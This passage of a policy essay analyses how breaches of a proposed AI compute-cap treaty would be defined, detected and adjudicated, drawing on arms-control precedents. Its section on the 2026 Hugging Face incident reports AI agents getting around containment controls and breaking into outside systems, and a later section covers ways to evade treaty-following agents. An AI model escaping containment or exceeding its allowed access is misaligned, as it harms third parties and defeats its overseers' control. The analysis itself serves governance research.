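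Conversely, the text prohibits some training that the commentary would allow. A new model with 10^23 FLOP of pre-training and a single post-training run of 3 × 10^23 would use less than half of the overall cap, but the text prohibits it because no post-training run may exceed 10^23. According to the commentary, this lower limit is meant for models that already existed when the agreement took effect. Two governments could therefore quote the document accurately and still disagree about whether the run was a breach.

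In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model produces many attempted answers, and the training program adjusts the model according to their scores. Article II counts any "computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which could cover the whole cycle or just the adjustment. The ambiguity matters because producing the answers can take more computing than adjusting the model.

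The draft does not mention distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company trained a model with 10^25 FLOP before the agreement. It uses that model to write examples, then trains a small model on them with 9 × 10^21 FLOP. If only the small model's training counts, the company need not report it. If the operations used to write the examples also count, the run might need approval. If the large model's original training counts too, the total would be ten times the cap, but this reading would prohibit most training on text written by existing models. The draft's technical body could leave distillation off its list of approved techniques, but that list applies only to runs above 10^22 FLOP.

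A government can also change its counting method after the event. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a critical account from a conservative American think tank, objects that in 1977 the Carter administration adopted a correction when estimating the yields of Soviet tests. Explosions previously estimated at 300 kilotons then counted as compliant. The correction had a physical basis, since the rock under the Soviet test site carries seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada, but critics thought the government was explaining away violations. Negotiators of a compute cap could reduce such suspicion by agreeing in advance on a counting formula with worked examples, including one for distillation.

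### Restricted research and permitted applications

The draft limits research as well as training, because algorithms improve. Article VIII restricts improvements to general-purpose training methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computing required. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training methods that could escape monitoring. Research for a particular application, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, is allowed as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities.

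Neither adverb has a numerical threshold, and the same discovery can fit both the permitted and the restricted category. If a hospital laboratory found a way to train a diagnostic model with a tenth of the usual data, its purpose would be medical, but the method might work just as well for a chatbot. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, as an example of an innovation that can speed up progress. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 in a paper about machine translation, so an official applying Article VIII that year could reasonably have called it a permitted application.

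A division of the technical body would answer researchers' questions about the boundary and sort restricted work into a monitored category and a banned one. If a laboratory had asked first and received approval, its state would have a good defence. The division could also move the boundary, but a paper published before the change would not become a breach, because a state breaches only obligations that bind it at the time. The draft requires each state to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries, which suggests that the discovery itself is not the violation.

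Companies would face similar problems in an agreement among themselves. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, lists using AI systems to improve other AI systems among the activities that developers might agree to limit. A broad reading of that limit would include a coding assistant that fixes a bug in training software, while a narrow reading might cover only a model that designs its successor.

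### When a company's act becomes its state's

Even an undisputed violation by a company is not automatically a violation by its state. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state commits an internationally wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations.

A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, which include ministries, armies, courts and provincial governments, even when officials exceed their authority. If an army's computing centre trained a model above the cap against the defence minister's orders, the training run would still be the state's act.

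To hold a state responsible for a private company's conduct, the accuser must normally show that the state instructed, directed or controlled that conduct. In 1986 the International Court of Justice refused to attribute the Nicaraguan contra rebels' abuses to the United States, which had financed and supported them, without proof that it had effective control of the operations in question. By this standard, a state would not be responsible for a laboratory's training runs just because it subsidised the chips, but it would be responsible for a particular prohibited run that its defence ministry ordered. State ownership is not enough by itself either, although a government that used its shareholding to obtain that specific run would be responsible for it.

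A state can also adopt private conduct later. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the initial attack was not Iran's act, but that the occupation became Iran's act when its leaders approved it and decided to prolong it. A government that discovered a company's illegal model and handed it to its intelligence service, instead of shutting it down, might become responsible for the violation in the same way. A minister's praise for the company's engineers would probably not count as adoption.

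Most disputes about private laboratories would instead concern the state's separate duty to prevent violations. Iran was responsible for failing to protect the US embassy in Tehran from the first day of its seizure in 1979. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that the massacre at Srebrenica was not attributable to Serbia, but that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. The court added that this duty requires a state to use the means reasonably available to it, but not to guarantee success.

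That ruling matters for the wording of an AI treaty, because a promise to "prevent" violations may be only a promise to try. In the MIRI draft, each state "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence, agrees not to "permit" training above the cap, and "ensures" that large chip clusters are in declared facilities. It need only make "reasonable efforts" on the sale and collection of loose chips. "Ensures" sounds like a guarantee, and "reasonable efforts" clearly is not one. The central cap's word, "permit", falls between them, so a state that knew nothing of a well-hidden private run could argue that it had not permitted it.

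### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models inside its own network, with some safeguards reduced. The models were working as agents, which carry out tasks on their own using software tools. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the controls designed to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Holland & Knight puts the number of agents at about 1,200 and says hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face.

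Nobody appears to have planned this. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis agreed that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

No frontier AI agreement in force seems to have covered the break-in, but it is useful for testing possible promises. Suppose the United States had promised China that no AI system developed on American territory would enter outside computers without permission. This is a promise of result, so the United States would have broken it as soon as the agents got in. China would not need to show harm unless the treaty made harm part of the violation.

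If the United States had promised only due care, the warnings before the incident would matter. The behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's own technical review, reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. If OpenAI had promised due care in a contract, these failures would be strong evidence against it. Under a treaty, a breach would depend on what the US government had done. It could have kept its promise despite OpenAI's carelessness if it had required secure testing, inspected laboratories and punished failures, but it would struggle to show that it had taken care if it had left the matter entirely to companies.

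The break-in would probably not have breached other promises, including the first-stage pledge in MIRI's May guide not to use AI for acts such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. "Use" normally implies a purpose, and nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, which also may not be critical infrastructure. A cap on training would not cover the break-in either, because the agents ran on existing models. If the draft's cap had been in force, training the internal research model behind most of the activity would almost certainly have broken it, but that would be a separate violation.

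The analysis is less certain if a government runs the AI agents. The International Law Commission wrote that an act of a state must involve an action or omission by a human being or group. For an army's AI agents, this could be an officer's decision to launch them or failure to stop them. An accuser might compare an agent that ignored its instructions to a soldier who exceeded orders, while the accused state would call it a faulty machine. No international court appears to have decided between these views.

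### Strict liability or fault

Whether a breach requires carelessness or bad intent depends on the treaty's wording and purpose, because the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility contain no general rule or presumption about fault.

Supporters of strict liability, under which an unintended violation is still a breach, can argue that losing control of an AI system is almost by definition unintended, so a treaty that excused every accident would excuse some of the events it was meant to prevent. Fault is also hard for an outsider to prove. Fortune (2026) reported that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's request, but that their analysis covered only 7 to 13 July. A rival government trying to prove that OpenAI had been careless in May or June would have had to rely heavily on the company's own account.

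Even under strict liability, a state could plead force majeure, which covers an irresistible force or an unforeseen event that makes compliance impossible. After two months of warnings, an escape would be hard to call unforeseen.

The case for a fault standard rests largely on the consequences of a breach. If every escape were a material breach, one careless laboratory could give a rival government a lawful way out of a treaty that both governments had tried to keep. Strict liability could also make developers less willing to publish accounts of their own failures, as OpenAI did, because such a report would prove that their country had violated a treaty.

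The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty shows how a strict promise can work in practice. It prohibited underground nuclear tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. Both superpowers had accidental leaks (National Security Archive, 2013). Moscow thought "debris" meant only particles, while Washington included gases. After an American test in December 1970 sent particles into Canada, the United States stopped underground testing for six months and worked on containing leaks. The Soviet Union generally denied its own leaks and asked Washington to stop raising them. Both governments kept their complaints largely private, and neither left the treaty over an accident. The drawback of this leniency was that Soviet leaks continued for years and Moscow made no major effort to reduce them.

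A strict duty to stop, report and repair would therefore suit AI accidents better than either automatic termination or quiet tolerance. The MIRI draft already requires a state that discovers a run above the limits to report and halt it. Negotiators could then reserve "material breach" for violations that a state ordered, knowingly allowed, concealed or failed to take reasonable care to prevent. They would have to write this into the treaty, since the ordinary definition of material breach does not mention fault. They would also need to let an accused state rebut the draft's assumption that every unauthorised run over the limits aims at superintelligence.

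## How a breach would be detected and how certain the finding could be

Before a state can show that a rival ordered, allowed or hid a prohibited training run, it has to find the chips and establish what they were computing. Inspectors could do much of the work of locating chips today if governments let them in. Establishing what a chip has computed is harder because most of the tools for it are still proposals or prototypes.

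David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, thinks it is impossible to verify China's compliance. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in September 2026, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, given strong political will and some cooperation from the monitored countries. Sacks is largely right about a rival that keeps inspectors out, but he is too pessimistic about one that admits them, at least for large data centres.

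### Finding the chips

The MIRI draft starts with registers in which each state lists the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above 16 H100s. Each state must give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and count broken chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. An inspector can check the register by counting the chips in a declared building, but the register gives no information about chips that the state left out.

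Sales records can expose some omissions, and they work best for new chips because few factories make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. Scher (2025) guessed in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories produce all the world's processors for AI chips. Inspectors at these factories could log every chip that left, though they would also need access to China's growing domestic supply chain.

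Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but only 15 per cent of them to specific buildings. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The three thousand chips in the opening case would be about one in 6,700 of the world's stock, so a state could hide enough chips for a serious violation within such a count's margin of error.

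Satellites can identify a large data centre by its cooling equipment and power lines. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this is reliable only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The table below shows how useful Scher and colleagues expect each method would be to foreign verifiers looking for a cluster. The times are for reaching 10^24 FLOP at the rate calculated earlier.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the cap | Satellite images | Electricity monitoring | Supply-chain records | Inspections | Whistleblowers |
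|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 10 months | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 5 years | Not useful | Not useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as dangerous training needs less computing, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail. Their draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that pace, a job that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years, far fewer than a satellite could reliably detect.

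Chips could eventually report their own location. A chip would reply to signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would show roughly where it was. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect this method to need better chip security, whereas inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

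### Checking what the chips did

In the opening case, both states know where the data centre is but disagree about whether its chips were training a model or serving users. Article VII of the draft would put inspectors and tamper-proof cameras inside such a building. This would show whether anyone had removed chips or changed the cabling, but not what the chips were computing.

Power meters show that the chips are busy, which the second state already admits. Training and serving users can produce different patterns of power use, but Scher and Thiergart expect the two to be hard to tell apart when a government tries to disguise one as the other. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could then learn what each kind of job looks like on those chips.

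Network traffic is more revealing. When thousands of chips train one model, groups of them process different data and exchange their updates at every step, which requires very fast connections. Chips that serve users mostly exchange text. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between groups to speeds that are fast enough for text but too slow for training. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips and think minor changes to existing technology would be enough.

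This method has two weaknesses. Developers are finding ways to train models with less communication, and a group of 128 H100s could still reach the cap by itself in about seven and a half months. Inspectors would have to check activity within each group as well as between groups.

Inspectors could also have the operator declare every job, then re-run a sample on separate machines. If the results match, the declaration is probably accurate for that sample. The inspectors then add up the chip-hours they have confirmed and check whether the unconfirmed chip-hours would be enough for a violation.

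A data centre with three thousand chips provides 2.16 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and an H100 cluster needs about 690,000 to reach the cap. Inspectors would therefore have to account for at least 68 per cent of those hours to rule out a prohibited run. At a data centre with thirty thousand chips, they would have to account for 97 per cent. Even if only a tenth of the smaller centre's hours went unexplained each month, the missing hours would be enough for a prohibited run in a little over three months.

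Re-running code to check for a breach requires a computing centre that both governments trust not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Researchers also need better ways to catch code written to pass a partial re-run while hiding something else.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assesses how soon states could use such methods. It describes six mostly independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, two kinds of attached monitoring device, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features and devices until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people need the least preparation. The study covers thousands of chips used for several months, but three thousand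 H100s could reach the draft's cap in ten days, so even all six layers together might need tightening to enforce that cap.

More recent work has not removed these doubts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), likewise describes mechanisms that vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

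Under the draft, the chip owner bears the burden of this uncertainty. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about a group of chips, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. A shutdown is easy to check but expensive for the owner. The draft also allows less physical access at facilities that matter to national security, where a government would have the best chance of hiding a prohibited run.

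### Trained models and banned research

A large training run is one long job on many linked chips, and inspectors only have to show that it did not happen. To police the use of trained models, they would have to know about every running copy and judge what each was doing. A model that writes accounting software and one that designs a better training method perform the same kind of calculation, so inspectors could not tell them apart from power and network readings. They would have to examine the requests and answers, which may contain trade secrets and private messages.

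Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights, the numbers that define it, inside one closely monitored data centre. This would not work for weights that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the cap in mid-2025 and expected many of them to be openly available. At the time, they did not think existing models could do enough AI research for this gap to matter much. They also warned that monitoring would become harder, perhaps impossible, if AI became much more capable before an agreement took effect.

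Banned research leaves even less physical evidence, so under Article IX of the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier work, so following many of them looks possible. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

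Inspectors might still find indirect evidence, such as an approved medium-sized training run that uses an unfamiliar algorithm, which somebody must have developed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms, including some aimed at secret projects and others at declared organisations. In his 2025 talk, Scher called verifying research bans one of the plan's weak points.

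### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

An engineer who worked on a secret project can provide evidence that meters can't record, such as an order from a minister. This evidence matters when a private company trained the model and the dispute is about whether its government knew. Article X of the draft forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, makes confidentiality agreements unenforceable against their disclosures, and offers them and their families asylum.

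Governments could set up a whistleblower programme quickly, but they could not know in advance how well it would work. Baker and colleagues point out that its success depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. A government hiding a breach could choose a small team and keep its suppliers uninformed. A whistleblower may be lying or may have seen only part of the project, so a report is usually better treated as a reason to inspect than as proof.

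Intelligence agencies can search without the other side's permission. The draft forbids states from interfering with one another's satellites and other remote monitoring, or deliberately hiding activities from that monitoring. It also lets the United States and China run their own verification efforts and gives both everything the technical body collects. The other members have no such guarantee, so they would depend more on what the technical body or those two countries chose to tell them.

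### Challenge inspections

When other evidence points to a particular site, the draft provides for a challenge inspection. The procedure runs as follows.

1. A party requests an inspection on the basis of credible information about dangerous AI activities, or the technical body's analysis prompts the Executive Council to consider one.
2. The Council can ask for more information, take no action or approve the inspection. Approval requires consensus.
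3. The host must give access within 24 hours of the Council's call. Meanwhile, others may watch the site, and officials from a party may search people and vehicles that leave.
4. The inspected state and the state that made the request must both approve the inspectors. The technical body helps by keeping lists of approved inspectors.
5. The inspectors report to the Council only what is relevant to the agreement.

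Inspectors may carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any party's territory, unless the Council changes the limit by consensus.

The vote on inspections is the weak point, because the draft does not exclude an accused Council member from it. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of their own data centres, even though each is the country the other most wants to inspect.

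The draft's procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's voting rule works the other way. Under Article IX, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all Executive Council members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

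The Chemical Weapons Convention's executive council appears never to have used its power to stop a challenge inspection, because no state is known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. A request is an open accusation, and a state that made one would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. After reports of chemical attacks in Syria, the convention's inspectors investigated through a fact-finding mission instead. A compute treaty should still follow the convention in denying the accused state a veto, since that state could otherwise block any inspection, but negotiators should not assume that governments will request inspections often.

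With twenty-four hours' notice, an operator could easily stop a training run and delete the files but would struggle to move three thousand chips. An inspection is therefore much better at proving that a hidden cluster exists than at proving what it computed. The draft partly compensates by treating an undeclared cluster above 16 H100s as a violation in itself. If the cluster is already on the register, as it might be in the opening case, inspectors would need earlier records from meters or network monitors to show what it computed.

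### The arithmetic of an alarm

Every detection method sometimes misses a violation and sometimes raises a false alarm. The probability that an alarm reflects a real violation depends on these two error rates and on how likely a violation was beforehand. Nobody has measured these figures for a compute treaty, so the numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose that 5 per cent of suspicious sites have treaty violations, that monitors detect 90 per cent of violations, and that they raise a false alarm at 10 per cent of compliant sites. Out of 1,000 suspicious sites, 50 have violations, and the monitors detect 45 of them. The monitors also raise false alarms at 95 of the 950 compliant sites. Only 45 of the 140 alarms are correct, so the chance that an alarm indicates a violation is 32 per cent.

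If the false-alarm rate falls to 1 per cent, the innocent sites produce only 9.5 alarms on average, and the chance that an alarm is real rises to 83 per cent. The general formula is:

chance of a real violation = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the chance of a violation as estimated before the alarm, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Even perfect detection would raise the first result only from 32 to 34 per cent. So when violations are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than improving detection.

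Governments may also accept the same reading and still disagree about whether a breach probably occurred, because they started from different beliefs. With the original error rates, a government that thought a violation 20 per cent likely beforehand should put the chance at 69 per cent after an alarm, while one that thought it 1 per cent likely should put it at only 8 per cent.

With the original figures, a second alarm would raise the chance that a breach occurred from 32 to 81 per cent if its errors were independent of the first's. An inspection can lower that chance. Suppose that inspectors would find proof at 80 per cent of the sites where the treaty had been broken and would never report a breach where there was none. If they visited after the first alarm and found nothing, the chance would fall from 32 to about 9 per cent.

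If analysts checked 200 buildings in one country every month for signs of a hidden data centre, and none contained one, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would still produce about 24 false alarms a year. This is more than the 20 challenge inspections the draft allows, so the analysts would need ways to dismiss some alarms without an inspection.

### Evidence the accuser will not show

The strongest evidence will often be secret. If the first state in the opening case learned about the training run from an intercepted message or a recruited engineer, it could lose the source by revealing how it knew. Baker and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of national intelligence, which they call "harder for third parties to verify" than other evidence.

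If the evidence is kept secret, a third state that hears only the conclusion cannot estimate the false-alarm rate or tell whether two agencies reached that conclusion independently or relied on the same informant. If they shared one informant, the second report would leave the chance of a violation near 32 per cent instead of raising it to 81. The accused state also cannot offer an innocent explanation for evidence it has not seen.

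As a partial remedy, the draft would have a division of the technical body receive intelligence in confidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has used satellite images and documents from its member states in this way, including in the case of Iran. But the two governments on the Council would still have to trust the division to protect their sources, and the other members would have to trust its judgement.

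Secret information is better used to direct inspectors, because their findings can be shown openly. In August 1998, news broke that American intelligence suspected North Korea of building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of bargaining, North Korea allowed an American team to visit in May 1999. The team found a mostly empty tunnel complex that was poorly suited to a reactor. The visit settled the question, but it came nine months after the story broke. In nine months, three thousand H100s could do enough computation to reach the draft's cap more than 25 times.

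### Treaty-following AI

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that carry out a state's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. If two states had agreed by treaty not to attack each other's power grids, such an agent would refuse an official's order to break into the other's grid. The other state would then need to know less about what officials had asked their agents to do, which is some of the most sensitive information a government has.

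The other state would still have to verify that the agents worked this way by testing the model and confirming that the tested version was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart discuss secure hardware that could help confirm which version is in use, but they doubt that today's chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. A state could also appear to comply by using treaty-following agents for most of its work and keeping a few others for whatever the treaty prohibits.

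An agent would also sometimes fail to recognise a breach. An official could divide a prohibited job into harmless-looking parts or give the agent false information about the total computing used. The agent would also need to interpret the treaty, and the MIRI draft's text and commentary are inconsistent on whether several stages of training count together. If each state built its own interpretation into its agents, both sets of agents could follow the treaty faithfully and still behave differently.

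Scher and Thiergart think that developers could probably make current systems refuse to violate agreements after a few years of research, but that doing so may be extremely difficult with more capable systems. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to contain them, which is a reason for caution even about current systems. The argument in the Institute's article also depends on solving the technical problems, and it focuses on agents deployed by states and does not cover those of private companies.

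If it worked, the idea would be most useful for promises about what AI agents may do, which are the hardest to monitor from outside. It would be much less useful for a cap on training, because engineers can start a prohibited run without an agent's help.

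## Who would decide that a breach had occurred

Inspectors, meters and informants produce evidence, but someone still has to decide what it proves, whether it amounts to a breach and what should happen next. In the opening case, the first state decided all three alone, in one announcement. A treaty can instead divide these decisions among several bodies. Which bodies the negotiators choose, and how those bodies vote, largely determines whether an accusation against the United States or China could ever lead to a ruling.

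### From allegation to consequence

An accusation can pass through four stages:

1. An allegation. One party claims that another has broken the treaty. This does not change anyone's obligations.
2. A technical finding. Somebody establishes the facts, for example that three thousand chips performed 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training in a month.
3. A legal ruling. Somebody decides whether those facts violate the treaty, whether the violation is material and whether the state is responsible for it.
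4. A decision on consequences. Somebody chooses between demanding a shutdown, imposing sanctions, suspending the treaty and doing nothing.

Engineers are well qualified to establish the technical facts but have no special authority to decide whether those facts amount to a breach. In a distillation case, for example, both governments could accept every number in the inspectors' report and still disagree about whether the older model's computing counts towards the cap. A ruling that a breach occurred would not settle the consequences, since the injured state may prefer to keep the treaty and demand compliance.

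Negotiators can also require more proof for the later stages. In the earlier example, a treaty might reasonably allow an inspection after one alarm, when the chance of a real violation is 32 per cent, but still forbid sanctions after two independent alarms, when the chance is 81 per cent.

International aviation has divided responsibility for handling disputes among several bodies since 1944. The International Court of Justice's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (1972) quotes the clauses that set out this division. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, decides disputes between states about the interpretation or application of the main aviation treaty, and the loser can appeal to the court or to an arbitral tribunal. Under a companion agreement on flying over other countries, a state can also complain of hardship. The council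 investigates and makes recommendations, but only the assembly of all members can suspend an uncooperative state's rights, by a two-thirds vote.

### Five possible deciders

| Decider | Speed | Technical expertise | Independence | Exposure to a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The complaining state | Hours or days | Varies, and it may see only its own evidence | None | None |
| A council of the parties | From days to never | Depends on its advisers | Low | Complete if it needs consensus, none if a majority decides |
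| A technical agency | Days or weeks once it has access | High | Fairly high, though members fund it and choose its head | None, unless members can overrule it |
| A court or arbitral tribunal | Usually more than a year | Low, but it can hear experts | High | None, but the accused must have accepted its jurisdiction |
| The UN Security Council | From hours to never | Low | Low | Any of five permanent members |

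The complaining state could decide fastest whether a breach had occurred, because it would not need to persuade anyone else. But it may want to resume training for reasons unrelated to the alleged breach, and it cannot be trusted to give the accused a fair hearing.

Courts can issue interim orders well before they reach a final judgment. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, less than three weeks after Ukraine had filed its case. Russia ignored the order. A court could likewise order a halt to a training run in time to matter, but the order would work only if the government concerned obeyed it.

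How quickly the Security Council acts depends on which state is accused. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, 2 August 1990, and imposed sanctions four days later. No permanent member wanted to protect Iraq. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either could veto sanctions against itself for breaking a compute cap.

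A technical agency offers the best combination of speed and knowledge for establishing the facts. It is less suited to choosing the consequences, because imposing sanctions on a country or releasing others from a treaty is a political decision that governments are unlikely to delegate to technical experts.

### The MIRI draft's procedure

Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues gives most of these jobs to the Executive Council:

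1. Notice. A state with a concern notifies the state it suspects and informs the Council and the Director-General of the technical body. The concern may be an ambiguous situation as well as a clear violation.
2. Acknowledgement. The suspected state confirms within 36 hours that it has received the notice.
3. Clarification. It explains itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten for a similar request.
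4. Referral. If the explanation does not resolve the matter, the concerned state may ask the Council to help adjudicate and may request a challenge inspection. The Council shares what it knows, and it may have the technical body gather documents or hold closed technical sessions.
5. Measures. If the Council determines that there was a violation, it may require extra monitoring or restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions, which can include military force.

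These deadlines are meant to be short enough for parties to wait for a ruling before they take protective action. Five days is quick by diplomatic standards, but three thousand H100s could complete about half of a prohibited run in that time. The deadlines also cover only the clarification stage. Article XI does not require the Council to issue a ruling, and it sets no deadline for one.

The Council acts only by consensus. Article III applies this rule to "proactive" decisions, a term the draft does not define. A lawyer might argue that a finding about a past violation is not "proactive", but the draft contains no other voting rule for such a finding. As with challenge inspections, an accused member need not stand aside.

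Suppose that in the opening case the United States accuses China, and the Council still has only these two members. China acknowledges the notice on the second day and replies on the fifth that it was using its chips to answer users. The United States refers the matter to the Council and proposes a finding of violation. China votes against it, so there is no finding and none of the measures in the fifth step can follow. The United States would probably have good evidence, because the technical body must pass everything it collects to both governments, but no ruling to show to anyone else. If China were the accuser, the United States could block a finding in the same way.

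States outside the Council would be in a weaker position. If Brazil accused either power, that power could block the finding, but if Brazil were accused, it would have no vote and the two powers could rule against it. Enlarging the Council would not help, because every new member could veto findings against itself.

The usual remedy is to exclude the accused from voting. ICAO's treaty goes further and bars any council member from voting on a dispute to which it is a party. Neither rule would work with a Council of two. If the United States accused China and neither could vote, nobody would be left to decide. If only China were excluded, the United States would rule on its own accusation. No voting rule can make this Council an impartial judge between its original members, so they need an outsider to decide.

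*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a different version of the proposal. It has the same five steps and deadlines but creates a council of 15 members instead of two. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the parties to the treaty elect the other ten by region. Most decisions, including approval of a challenge inspection, need a simple majority. If China were accused of a breach, it would have one vote and no veto, and could lose by 14 to 1.

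That version is fairer to accusers and to smaller states, but the two governments that matter most are less likely to sign it. Scher and colleagues say their two-member Council reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", and they expect both powers to insist on verification based on their own analysis. Under the Council procedure, a serious dispute between the two powers would therefore probably end in deadlock after five days, and each government would act on its own judgment.

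### Snapback in the Iran nuclear deal

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, faced the same problem and reversed the question put to the vote. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other participants were Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records that the Council endorsed the deal unanimously.

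The resolution lifted earlier UN sanctions but contained a way to restore them, which diplomats called snapback. A participating state could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" of the deal. The old sanctions then returned unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

Russia or China could ordinarily have vetoed new sanctions on Iran. Under snapback, a permanent member that wanted the old sanctions back could veto the resolution needed to keep them lifted. Britain, France or the United States could therefore accuse Iran of a breach and then stop the Council from rejecting the accusation.

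No court had to rule that Iran had broken its commitments under the nuclear deal before the sanctions returned. The International Atomic Energy Agency supplied technical findings, and in Resolution 2231 the Security Council asked the agency's head to report to it whenever he had reasonable grounds for concern, according to a United Nations summary. In a dispute, the participants could also consult a three-member advisory board, whose opinion would not bind them.

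The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after President Trump had withdrawn the country from the deal. In *Letter dated 21 August 2020*, Kelly Craft (2020), the American ambassador to the UN, argued that it still had the right to do so. Paragraph 10 of the resolution names the United States as a participant, and paragraph 11 lets any "JCPOA participant State" start snapback. The word "State" excludes the European Union, which is also on the list of participants. Craft therefore argued that the Council had considered who should hold the right and had chosen not to limit it to states still in the deal, and that only another resolution could change this.

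Craft also answered the objection that a state in breach of its own commitments cannot enforce them against others. The International Court of Justice had applied a similar principle in 1971 to South Africa's rule over Namibia. She replied that the nuclear deal consisted of non-binding political commitments, so the United States had broken no law by leaving it. She added that Iran still benefited from Resolution 2231 while violating its limits on arms transfers.

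The textual argument was respectable, but few governments accepted it. Trump's order of May 2018 was titled "Ceasing U.S. Participation" in the deal, and thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members told the Council's president that the American notice had no effect. The Council's president declined to act on the notice. The United States announced in September 2020 that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government acted as though they were. The Biden administration withdrew the notice in February 2021. In December 2022, the UN Secretary-General was still reporting on how states carried out the resolution, in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2022).

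The drafters had removed the veto over the consequence of a notice but had not named anyone to decide whether the notice was valid. A compute treaty with a similar mechanism should say whether a state can still use it after leaving the treaty or exceeding the compute cap itself.

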